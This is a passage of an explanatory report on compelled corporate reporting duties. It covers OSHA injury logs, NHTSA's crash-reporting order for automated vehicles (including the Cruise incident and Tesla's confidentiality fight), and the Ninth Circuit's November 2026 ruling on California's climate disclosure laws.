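The 2023 rule took effect on January 1, 2024, and OSHA does not appear to have replaced it as of 2026. Employers must file each year's data by March 2 of the following year and include their legal company name. In 2020, more than 18,000 workplaces had identified themselves only by a code, which made their data hard to search. OSHA estimated that the rule would cost each affected workplace with 100 or more employees an average of $136 a year.

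OSHA does not collect the names of workers or their doctors, and it uses software to remove other identifying details before it posts a case. The rule does not require OSHA to publish the records. OSHA says it intends to publish them under a separate provision, section 8(g)(1) of the Act, which allows it to "compile, analyze, and publish" the information it collects. A future administration could therefore take the records offline without changing employers' duty to file them.

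## Automated vehicles: crash reports to the federal safety regulator

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has required companies that make or run automated vehicles to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The companies know that NHTSA will put most of each report online. A federal duty to report harm involving AI systems is therefore older than the state laws that require frontier developers to report incidents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

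NHTSA could issue the order without a new law because Congress had already let it require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it and serves with a copy. Private drivers and independent dealers have no duty to report. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the order first named 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing companies. By May 2026 it named 106.

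### Which crashes count

The order covers two kinds of system. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay full attention throughout. An automated driving system (levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, uses an automated driving system.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash is reportable only if the system was on, or someone tried and failed to switch it on, at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. Without the 30-second margin, a company could leave out a crash in which the software handed control back to the driver a second before impact.

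A company may have to report a crash even if its automated vehicle did not hit anything. For example, when a robotaxi brakes sharply and a truck behind it swerves into a cyclist, the robotaxi company must report the crash if someone alleges that the braking contributed to it.

The deadline depends on the kind of system and the harm:

| What happened | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
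|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | No report | 5 days |
| Property damage only | No report | The 15th of the next month |

A company must report property damage if it expects the damage to exceed $1,000. If it expects damage of $1,000 or less, it must report it only if its vehicle was the only one in the crash or struck another vehicle or object.

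The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from the vehicle's own data, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the information or disagrees with it, much as drug makers must report adverse events without deciding the cause. The order's instructions contain no equivalent of the drug makers' no-admission clause, but a company reports only that a crash happened, or that someone says it did, and does not have to say that its software was to blame.

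NHTSA says it made the definition of a crash broad and objective so that companies would have fewer "subjective judgment calls" to make. A company must still estimate the cost of damage and say whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions the company designed the system to handle). These are engineering judgements, like a factory's estimate of its emissions.

### How the order has changed

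The original order gave companies 24 hours to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA relaxed the order in an amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025. When the second Trump administration took office, some people had expected it to repeal the order, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a note by the law firm Sidley.

The amendment replaced the 24-hour deadline with the five-day one. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. If several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, usually only one must report a crash. NHTSA also shortened the form and added the property damage limits, which exclude many cases in which another car bumped into a stationary robotaxi.

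NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice seeking approval to keep collecting the reports, estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on them, down from 31,319. A typical report takes about two hours. An engineer spends half of that time, and two managers and a lawyer split the rest.

NHTSA received fourteen comments on its plan to continue requiring crash reports. Most supported the plan but asked for changes, and NHTSA made none. It decided not to require reports of near misses because they would add to companies' work. It kept the 30-second rule because control takes time to pass between car and driver, and drivers can be confused about whether they or the car is in control. The current order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

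### What companies may withhold

Each month NHTSA posts data files that give the company, the vehicle's make and model, the month of the crash, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit and a written account of what happened. It removes personal information, including the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number.

The order tells companies that NHTSA will publish everything else except three fields, which they may ask it to keep confidential:

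- the version of the automation system
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain
- the written account, or narrative

NHTSA treats the other fields as public because police and existing crash databases already make that kind of information widely available. To withhold one of the three, a company must mark it on the form and send NHTSA a letter justifying the request. In the narrative, it must also put brackets around the words it wants to withhold. NHTSA keeps the information secret until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid.

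The three fields often contain what an outsider would most want to know. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons. Consumer Reports, in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, supported the order but complained that it lets companies hide potentially critical details.

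*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA in 2024 under the Freedom of Information Act for more of the data, and Tesla asked the court to keep it confidential. Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its technology works, and perhaps to count the crashes linked to each system, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* quotes Tesla's warning of "financial and economic harm".

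Tesla won most of the case. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington, D.C. found the version data and the narratives confidential because releasing them would harm Tesla's competitive position. The judge was not convinced that releasing the operational design domain field would cause such harm.

Tesla's argument also shows why the public might want the data. If one version of the software crashes more often than another, a rival could exploit that, but someone deciding whether to use that version would also want to know. The ruling affects only what the public can see, since NHTSA receives the unredacted reports.

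Disputes over secrecy in crash data predate the order. In 2008, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not withhold key data from an earlier NHTSA warning program, as Automotive Fleet's *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public* (2008) reported.

### Thousands of crashes, but no mileage

NHTSA expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year, 3,704 involving Level 2 driver assistance and 5,425 involving automated driving systems. It says the Level 2 forecast matches what it has received under the amended order.

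The totals do not show that automated driving systems are more dangerous than Level 2 driver assistance, because companies must report minor property damage only for automated driving systems. NHTSA's web page for the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that companies also learn of crashes in different ways. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost at once. Other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. A company that monitors its cars closely can therefore appear to have a worse record than one that does not.

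The most serious gap is that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. FDA's drug database has the same weakness, but NHTSA could fix this one more easily because the companies have the missing figures. NHTSA said in its *Initial Data Release Advanced Vehicle Technologies*, which accompanied the first published figures in 2022, that manufacturers held this information and that the crash data could not be used to compare manufacturers' safety.

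Carmakers have also complained about the gap. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, supports greater transparency but objects in *NHTSA Standing General Order Crash Data* that the data are not enough to judge how safe these systems are, particularly compared with ordinary driving. In 2026, commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, and it refused. It said the order was an early warning system for defects, not a way to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it could ask for mileage when it investigated a company.

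That is a reasonable answer if the only aim is to find defects, since one strange crash may be enough to start an investigation. It is less helpful for checking a company's safety claims. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and wrote that Tesla appeared to have promoted its Full Self-Driving software with misleading and incomplete statistics. The office blamed both Tesla and gaps in NHTSA's data collection.

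NHTSA says the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. In one investigation file, NHTSA notes that Tesla reported a fatal crash on June 27, 2024 and the next day began developing an update to the software that detects when its cameras cannot see well. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the report prompted the work. The crash had happened on November 28, 2023, seven months before Tesla reported it.

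### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the victim into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day. Its report described the collision but not the dragging, which Cruise employees already knew about. A second report, which the order at the time required within ten days, also left out the dragging.

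In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also had to give the agency a plan for complying with the order and regular information about its operations, including its mileage, which NHTSA does not ask other companies to report. That November, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. It did so under an agreement with the Justice Department that let it avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms.

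These penalties were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Under the order, companies now face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise suffered more from the loss of its California driverless permits, which the state suspended in October 2023 partly because officials believed the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

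Cruise got into trouble for leaving out the dragging, and NHTSA did not have to prove that the company's software was defective or that it had caused the first collision. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, but a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The reviewers blamed bad judgement more than a plan to deceive.

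The case also shows how much the system depends on companies' honesty. Some commenters in 2026 wanted independent checks on the reports. NHTSA replied that this would delay the reports, which are meant to alert it to crashes while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it compares them with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

### Objections from industry

The objections that NHTSA answered in 2026 were mostly practical. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted companies to have five business days to report serious crashes instead of five calendar days. One commenter wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order. Others disputed the definitions of "crash" and "notice", or thought NHTSA had underestimated the work involved. NHTSA's replies mention no First Amendment objection.

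Tesla's argument about competitive harm resembles the business groups' compelled speech claim over injury logs, but Tesla relied on a Freedom of Information Act exemption and kept most of the disputed data secret without a constitutional ruling. Companies have continued to use this protection. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA not to disclose material it had supplied in answer to questions about 22 reported incidents.

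If NHTSA proposes a permanent regulation, companies will have another chance to raise a speech claim. The narrative would be the most natural part of the form to challenge, because it is the only part that a company must write in its own words. But the narrative is just a description of where the vehicle was, what it did and what it hit.

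## Large companies in California: emissions figures and climate-risk reports

No court appears to have decided whether crash reports, injury logs or toxic release forms are compelled speech. On November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two newer California requirements that resemble them. One requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, much as factories report toxic releases, and the other requires them to publish a report on how climate change could hurt their business. The court let part of the emissions reporting go ahead but found the rest of it, and the entire risk report requirement, likely unconstitutional. This seems to be the first time a federal appeals court has reviewed an emissions inventory and a risk report together.

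### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on October 7, 2023, making California the first state to require such disclosures. SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, applies to American companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, applies to those with more than $500 million. According to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

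SB 253 requires emissions figures every year, divided into three "scopes". Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a law firm's note on the decision, gives the definitions. For a large baking company, they would work like this:

- **Scope 1** covers sources the company owns or controls, such as its gas ovens and delivery trucks.
- **Scope 2** covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. The power station burns the fuel, but the baker uses the power.
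- **Scope 3** covers all other indirect emissions, from suppliers and customers alike. These include the fertilizer on the wheat farms, the trucks of outside haulers and the toasters in customers' kitchens.

The baker can work out Scope 1 mostly from its own bills. Burning a therm of natural gas, the unit on many American gas bills, releases about 5.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If the ovens use 10 million therms a year:

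10,000,000 × 5.3 kg = 53,000 metric tons

Scope 3 emissions are harder to calculate because the baker does not know how much fertilizer thousands of farmers used. It can ask them or use an industry average. If it buys 400,000 tons of flour and assumes that each ton caused half a ton of emissions, it adds 200,000 tons to its Scope 3 figure. If the average is wrong by a third for these farms, the error is larger than all the emissions from the baker's ovens.

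Adding up different companies' Scope 3 figures also does not give a meaningful total, because several companies can count the same emissions. For example, the diesel burned in a farmer's tractor counts toward the Scope 3 emissions of the miller, the baker and the supermarket.

Still, leaving out Scope 3 would distort the picture of some businesses. Columbia Law School's *Scope 3 Emissions in Corporate Reporting* (2025) gives the example of fossil fuel companies, whose Scope 3 emissions include those from burning the coal, oil and gas they sell. It argues that investors need Scope 3 figures to judge whether a company depends on suppliers or customers that new climate rules or changing markets could seriously harm.

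SB 261 requires a published report every two years on "climate-related financial risk", which the statute defines as a material risk of harm to the company's immediate or long-term financial outcomes from physical and transition risks. For the baker, a drought that ruins the wheat harvest would be a physical risk, while a tax on natural gas would be a transition risk, meaning one that comes from the shift to a low-carbon economy. The company must also describe what it has done to reduce and adapt to the risks it identifies.

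Companies have some choice of format. The law firm O'Melveny explains that California's draft guidance let them follow the recommendations of an international task force on climate disclosure or a later international accounting standard, among other options. But unlike EPA, which fixed the wind speed and the size of the spill for chemical plants, California did not set the assumptions. The baker would have to decide for itself how likely a gas tax is and how much it would matter.

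### From the first request to the January argument

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had fought OSHA's plan to publish injury records, sued in 2024 along with the California Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and other business groups. They claimed that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened trade between states. Compelled speech, the sixth of seven claims in the OSHA suit, came first in this one and was the only claim that mattered on appeal. The suit names the chair of the California Air Resources Board, the agency that carries out the laws, so its title changed from *v. Randolph* to *v. Sanchez* when a new chair took over.

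The groups asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the laws while the case continued. Judge Otis Wright, a federal trial judge in Los Angeles, refused on August 13, 2025. According to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit* (2026), a collection of case summaries, he found that both laws regulate commercial speech and that the groups would probably lose. He applied Central Hudson review and, for the emissions law, the more lenient Zauderer review as well.

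On appeal, the Chamber challenged the state's reasons for requiring the information. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), the Chamber argued that investors' "curiosity" cannot justify compelled speech, that nothing showed the laws would cut emissions meaningfully, and that the state had not proved companies were widely deceiving people.

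Because the first climate-risk reports were due on January 1, 2026, the groups asked the Ninth Circuit in late October to decide by November 3 whether to block the laws during the appeal. Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* records that the court declined to promise a decision by then, but scheduled the argument for January. The docket, the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25A561* (2025), shows that the groups applied to Justice Elena Kagan for an injunction on November 10, with support from Iowa.

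On November 18 the Ninth Circuit (2025) issued a two-sentence order that blocked SB 261 but not SB 253. The groups withdrew their Supreme Court application the same day, so the Court never ruled on it.

The order gave no reasons. Morrison Foerster pointed out that the judges might have thought the groups would probably win on SB 261, or only that a pause would do less harm than letting the deadline pass. In *U.S. Chamber Welcomes Decision to Pause California Climate Disclosure Law* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce presented the order as protecting businesses' First Amendment rights, but also complained about costs and about one state imposing such a burden.

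Judges Jacqueline Nguyen, Mark Bennett and Kiyo Matsumoto heard the appeal on January 9, 2026. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws* notes that they were appointed by Presidents Obama, Trump and George W. Bush, respectively. The discussion was mostly about speech, not climate policy. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* describes the judges testing where to draw a line between standardized data and narrative that depends on a company's judgement.

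The Chamber's lawyer wanted strict scrutiny for both laws. According to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*, the lawyer argued that the reports are not closely tied to any product or sale, because they concern every product a company makes and have nothing to do with an advertisement. Gibson Dunn, the firm representing the groups, had made a similar point about SB 261 in November. The law covered companies that had never spoken publicly about climate change or sold anything in California, with penalties of up to $50,000 a year. The lenient test, by contrast, came from the case of Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who had chosen to advertise.

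### The decision of November 9, 2026

The judges divided. Nguyen wrote the majority opinion, which reached different results for different duties:

| Duty | Commercial speech? | Test applied | Likely constitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions (SB 253) | Yes | Central Hudson review | Yes |
| Scope 3 emissions (SB 253) | No | Strict scrutiny | No |
| Climate-risk report (SB 261) | No | Strict scrutiny | No |

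Bennett agreed with part of this outcome and dissented from the rest, so at least one of the results rests on only two votes.

### A company's own emissions

The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions" (quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's note *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). On this reasoning, a company with high emissions may be a riskier investment, and the majority wrote that emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets".

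This is a generous reading of "commercial speech", since an emissions inventory doesn't offer anyone shares. In *X Corp.*, the same court had refused to treat content moderation reports as commercial speech, partly because they were not advertisements. According to WilmerHale, the majority in *Sanchez* said that the laws in recent strict scrutiny cases were different. SB 253 doesn't require companies to accept blame, say whether their emissions are right or wrong, or support California's climate policies. FDA's no-admission clause similarly separates reporting a fact from accepting blame for it.

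The link to investors is convincing for a company that regularly sells shares or bonds, but weaker for a family business that has never sought outside money. The groups argued that California should have limited the duty to public companies. The court rejected that argument because Central Hudson review does not require a perfect fit between a law and its purpose, and because large private companies also borrow money and find buyers.

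California gave three reasons for the emissions law. The majority accepted two as substantial: giving investors accurate information that companies have and investors lack, and reducing emissions. It rejected the third, preventing misleading speech. The state had argued that some companies misled consumers by advertising themselves as environmentally responsible. According to Morrison Foerster, the court found no proof that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. It also did not think that lobbying against climate laws while using green branding was inherently misleading.

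California also had to show that disclosure works, and it had better evidence than OSHA had for publishing injury logs. The court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. These studies must concern other reporting programs, since the first SB 253 reports were not due until the day after the ruling. The effect in California could be smaller, because companies that already disclose their emissions elsewhere may have less left to cut.

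The groups also proposed that the state estimate companies' emissions itself, so that the companies would not have to say anything. The court did not think California had to do this. A baking company, for example, knows how much gas it burned, while a state official would have to guess.

The trial judge applied Zauderer review to SB 253. The Ninth Circuit found that the reporting duty would probably pass the stricter Central Hudson test and left open whether the more lenient Zauderer test applied. It therefore did not have to decide whether emissions figures are "uncontroversial", a term that has caused much difficulty since *NIFLA*.

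### Other people's emissions

Scope 3 figures are also numbers, but the majority did not regard them as commercial speech and so applied strict scrutiny. It found that the figures, which concern what suppliers and customers do, were "insufficiently tethered to the reporting entity’s own operations and capital transactions".

The majority assumed that California's interests were compelling but thought the law was not narrowly tailored to them, mainly because the figures would be unreliable. A company would have to collect data from suppliers, contractors and others, or use industry averages and similar substitutes. Morrison Foerster reports that the court found neither method accurate enough to justify mandatory reporting when the state could encourage voluntary reporting or produce its own estimates. The majority also thought that the connection between Scope 3 emissions and an investor's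 decision was "too attenuated", and that California had offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

State-made estimates were not a good enough alternative to defeat the law's Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirements, but they helped to defeat its Scope 3 requirement. This is partly because companies would also have to estimate their Scope 3 emissions, which leaves the state at less of a disadvantage, and partly because the court applied a tougher test to Scope 3.

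The ruling leaves open the possibility that an estimate can be a fact. Scope 1 figures, like many factories' toxic release figures, also depend on standard factors, such as the amount of carbon dioxide per therm. The court objected to estimating other people's conduct from data that the company does not control. Scope 2 figures are close to what the court objected to, because the emissions come from a power station that the baker does not own. But the baker chooses to buy the electricity and has a bill showing how much it used.

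The majority's reasoning fits the baker's wheat farms well but an oil company less well. An oil company knows how many barrels it sold and can estimate the emissions from burning them with fairly simple arithmetic. Investors also have a direct interest in those emissions, because a rule that made people burn less oil would cut the company's sales. Columbia Law School's argument for Scope 3 reporting is strongest for companies like this. California might have had a better chance with a narrower duty that covered only emissions from burning the fuels a company sells, though it would still have had to persuade the court that the figures were commercial speech, or survive strict scrutiny.

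### Predictions about climate risk

The majority objected more fundamentally to SB 261, holding that it compels noncommercial speech because companies must disclose, among other things, "subjective ideological assessments". WilmerHale quotes the majority's conclusion that companies would in effect have to answer "a speculative and contested policy question".

The court contrasted climate-risk reports with figures for past emissions. To write a climate-risk report, a company must predict uncertain events, including future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. It must also decide how climate change should influence its business model and strategy. The court regarded the predictions as speculative and the decision as a value judgement, on a politically divisive subject and within a framework the state had chosen.

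Both laws concern climate change, so the topic alone cannot explain why the court treated them differently. A company can report how much gas it burned without taking a position on climate policy. It is harder to say how much a future climate law threatens the business without expressing a view of what lawmakers will do, and perhaps of whether the threat is serious. *NIFLA* left unclear whether a factual statement is controversial just because its subject is. The treatment of Scope 1 and 2 emissions suggests that it is not, but the court did not decide this because it never ruled on *Zauderer* review.

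The court then found that SB 261 failed strict scrutiny because California could inform investors in less restrictive ways, such as giving companies incentives to disclose voluntarily. The state also had not shown that the reports would reduce emissions, which it could regulate directly.

That last argument could defeat many disclosure laws, because a state that makes companies report a hazard could nearly always regulate the hazard instead. Most companies would find an emissions limit more burdensome than a report every two years, but a limit does not compel speech, and courts applying strict scrutiny look at the burden on speech. A court that applies this test may therefore push a state toward heavier regulation or toward doing nothing.

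The majority arguably made SB 261 sound more ideological than it is. The statute covers the risk of harm to the company's own finances. If the baker has a warehouse on a flood plain, an estimate of the chance of losing it is a business forecast that insurers and lenders routinely ask for, and it is not obviously political. Public companies already describe material risks in their federal securities filings, including the risk of new legislation. Wright had found the report to be commercial speech.

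The majority's answer works better for the parts of the report that cover strategy and predict lawsuits, legislation and reputational harm. Two honest managers at the same company could disagree about these matters, and the state had set no method for settling the disagreement. Yet the court found the whole law likely unconstitutional, including the duty to describe measures the company has already adopted, which looks much more like a fact. A state that requires facts and judgements in the same report risks having courts block the factual requirements too, as happened in *X Corp.* with plain statistics organized under contested categories.

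### What the ruling leaves open

The Reuters report *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) called the decision a partial victory for the business groups. The Chamber called it a First Amendment victory, according to The Dispute Index, while the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta and the Environmental Defense Fund defended the laws. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies on sustainability, had filed a brief on California's side and reaffirmed its support for the laws.

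The immediate effect on companies was small. They still had to file Scope 1 and 2 figures by November 10. Scope 3 reporting was not due to start until 2027, and SB 261 had been on hold for a year.

The Ninth Circuit decided only which side was likely to win. The case goes back to the trial court, where both sides can offer more evidence. California could look for studies linking Scope 3 reporting to lower emissions, since it had none on appeal. The groups could challenge the studies behind the 7 to 8 percent figure. New evidence is less likely to save SB 261, because the main objection was to what the law requires companies to say.

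The trial court must also decide whether Scope 3 is severable, meaning the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. That depends largely on whether California's legislature would have wanted the smaller law on its own, not on the First Amendment. If Scope 3 is not severable, Morrison Foerster expects the courts to block the whole law. Companies would then no longer have to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, even though the Ninth Circuit found that requirement likely constitutional.

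Either side could ask a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale put the deadline at around November 23 and thought further review likely because the judges had disagreed. The Dispute Index's timeline, last updated on November 23, listed no petition, though one could have been filed later. The side that lost on any of the duties could also ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The Court has not yet considered either law. California's legislature could also pass a narrower law in 2027 without waiting for the courts.

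## Why the older duties were rarely challenged

Business groups persuaded a court to block much of California's climate reporting on free speech grounds. Chemical makers, drug companies and employers had the same constitutional right for decades and hardly used it against their own reporting duties. Six explanations are plausible:

1. Lawyers and judges did not think of a regulatory filing as speech.
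2. The agency published the information, so the company did not have to address the public.
3. The reports contained counts, events or fixed calculations rather than opinions.
4. Companies accepted reporting as a condition of doing something dangerous.
5. Companies had better legal arguments.
6. Court decisions before 2018 made a speech claim look hopeless.

These reasons overlap, and none fits every case. Some are more useful for explaining why companies did not sue than for predicting whether they would have won.

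### Filings that nobody called speech

Courts usually argue about which test a speech law must pass, but *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* (Schauer, 2003) focuses more on whether the First Amendment applies at all. Governments regulate a great deal of speech, such as what companies tell investors under securities law, without any judge mentioning the First Amendment. According to the paper, most such rules survive because courts never apply a demanding test to them.

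Schauer thought that legal reasoning explains only a small part of why some policy questions become constitutional ones and others do not. *Constitutional Acceptance in a Polarized Era*, a tribute to his work, quotes his list of the "political, social, cultural, historical, psychological, rhetorical, and economic forces" that also contribute. In *First Amendment Coverage*, Shanor (2018) writes that courts have historically left tax returns and much administrative regulation outside the First Amendment, but adds that the boundaries are moving.

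Two appeals courts came close to holding that the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech does not cover required filings. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a Missouri lawyer had received $53,160 in cash for one client and two payments of $10,000 for another. Businesses must report cash payments of more than $10,000 to the Internal Revenue Service and identify who paid. Sindel sent in the forms without the names and argued, among other things, that completing them would be compelled speech. The court rejected this argument in one paragraph. It held that the right not to speak protects people only from having to spread a political or ideological message, and that Sindel only had to pass on facts his clients had given him voluntarily.

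That reasoning is weak. The Eighth Circuit did not mention *Riley*, in which the Supreme Court had said seven years earlier that a compelled statement of fact burdens speech just as a compelled opinion does.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), a hedge fund objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) which shares it owned. Investment managers with at least $100 million in securities must file a list of their holdings every quarter, which the SEC normally publishes. The fund feared that publication would drive up the price of shares it was still buying. It asked the SEC to keep its holdings secret, but would not provide the details the SEC needed to consider the request. The judges compared the filing to a tax return and to other "oft unnoticed forms of disclosure" that government needs to function. The Supreme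 Court declined to hear the fund's appeal that June (Stride, 2011, *Fund's Disclosure Fight Falls Short In Supreme Court*).

This explanation fits the factory cases well. Manufacturers fought EPA in an appeals court over a single solvent, but apparently they either did not think to argue that the form itself was speech or did not consider the argument worthwhile. The explanation still leaves open why so many well-paid lawyers overlooked it.

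Challenges to these duties have also become less rare. By 2016 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was arguing that publishing injury logs would be compelled speech, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied the First Amendment to reports that California had promised to keep confidential. Even before then, courts disagreed about laws that compel people to report facts. *The Law of Compelled Speech* describes two courts that upheld duties to report suspected child abuse by comparing them to tax law, and another that upheld such a duty only after applying strict scrutiny. But the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that prison guards could not demand that an inmate report other inmates' crimes.

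### The agency as publisher

EPA publishes the toxic release figures, so factories don't have to. *Full Value* gives some legal support to this arrangement, because the judges stressed that the fund's only audience was "the Commission—not the public".

However, the D.C. Circuit ruled only on the duty to give the SEC enough information to consider a request for secrecy. It declined to decide the fund's objection to publication because the SEC might still have agreed to keep the holdings confidential. A factory can't get that kind of exemption for the pounds it reports, so *Full Value* does not settle whether a company can refuse to file a report that the agency is certain to publish.

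*Riley* is more helpful to regulators, even though the government lost. North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money they collected over the past year had gone to charity. The Supreme Court suggested that the state could instead publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file. Volokh points out that this suggestion makes sense only if the state may demand the forms. The Toxics Release Inventory works similarly, in that companies report their chemical releases to the government, which publishes the data.

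But the explanation does not easily account for why companies did not sue. If they mainly objected to addressing the public, they should have challenged the duties that require it. Employers must post their annual injury totals at the workplace, and EPA's 2024 rule requires chemical plants to answer questions from people who live nearby. Neither requirement seems to have led to a notable free speech claim. The prominent suit over injury logs challenged publication by the agency.

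Whether a report is confidential also doesn't predict how courts now rule. The Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement to file confidential reports in *NetChoice* but let a requirement to publish emissions figures go ahead in the climate case.

### Counts, events and fixed calculations

The older reports mostly contain information that a company can get right or wrong. Whether a required disclosure is of this kind is the best guide to the recent decisions. The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling allowed the requirement that companies report their own emissions figures but blocked the one that called for predictions, and the decision in *X Corp.* depended on categories, such as hate speech, that each company had to define for itself.

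Judges were uneasy about compelled opinions in filings long before that. A later version of the form in Sindel's case asked the lawyer to tick a box if a payment was a "suspicious transaction", which included any sign of possible illegal activity. The Eighth Circuit saw nothing wrong with making lawyers hand over names and amounts, but it saw serious problems with making them give the government an opinion about their own clients. Its concern was the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer, not free speech, and it did not have to decide the point because the later form covered only the client whose identity was privileged.

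A duty to disclose a plain number does not always survive a legal challenge. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that fundraisers state the percentage of donations that reached charity. That percentage is as much a count as the pounds of solvent that left a factory, but fundraisers had to state it while asking for money, which changed their pitch. Under Volokh's distinction, a factory's form is a stand-alone statement that does not alter a pitch.

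California's supreme court relied on a similar distinction when it upheld a law requiring companies that process prescription drug claims to compile certain statistics and send them to their customers. The court noted that this duty, unlike the one in *Riley*, was not linked to any other fully protected speech, so the companies could comply without changing anything else they wanted to say.

The older hazard reports have both advantages, since they are mostly factual and separate from the company's other statements. That would help the government in court, but it is a less convincing explanation for why companies rarely sued. Parts of the older duties call for judgement, such as choosing an alternative accident scenario, analyzing a drug's side effects or deciding whether a worker hurt their back at work. Companies do not appear to have brought notable speech challenges to those parts either.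 No-admission clauses may have reduced the motive to sue, but the chemical accident and toxic release forms are not known for having such clauses.

### Permission to do something dangerous

A company that wants to sell a drug or keep tons of chlorine near a town is asking other people to bear a risk. It seems fair to require the company to describe that risk, and companies may have accepted this as a condition of doing business.

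In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made doctors tell patients about the risks of an abortion before performing one, because the speech was part of practicing medicine, which the state could regulate. Volokh thinks the principle probably covers the risks of physical conduct generally, and notes that state courts have upheld laws requiring people with HIV to tell their sexual partners. In *NIFLA*, the Court kept the principle but limited it to information closely related to a particular act. A worst-case scenario for a particular tank might qualify, although *Casey* concerned a warning to the person at risk, and the scenario EPA requires goes to a regulator.

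The explanation fits drug makers best, but it fits factories and ordinary employers poorly because most of them have no license to lose. If the threat of losing a license had kept companies from suing, unlicensed companies should have sued more often.

The older duties may have been rarely challenged because they all concern physical activities that the government could restrict or ban outright, whether or not it licenses them. A social media company's business consists largely of carrying and selecting speech, so a report on how it does this is much closer to what the First Amendment protects. California's climate-risk law applied to companies because of their revenue, regardless of whether they did anything hazardous.

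### Better arguments than free speech

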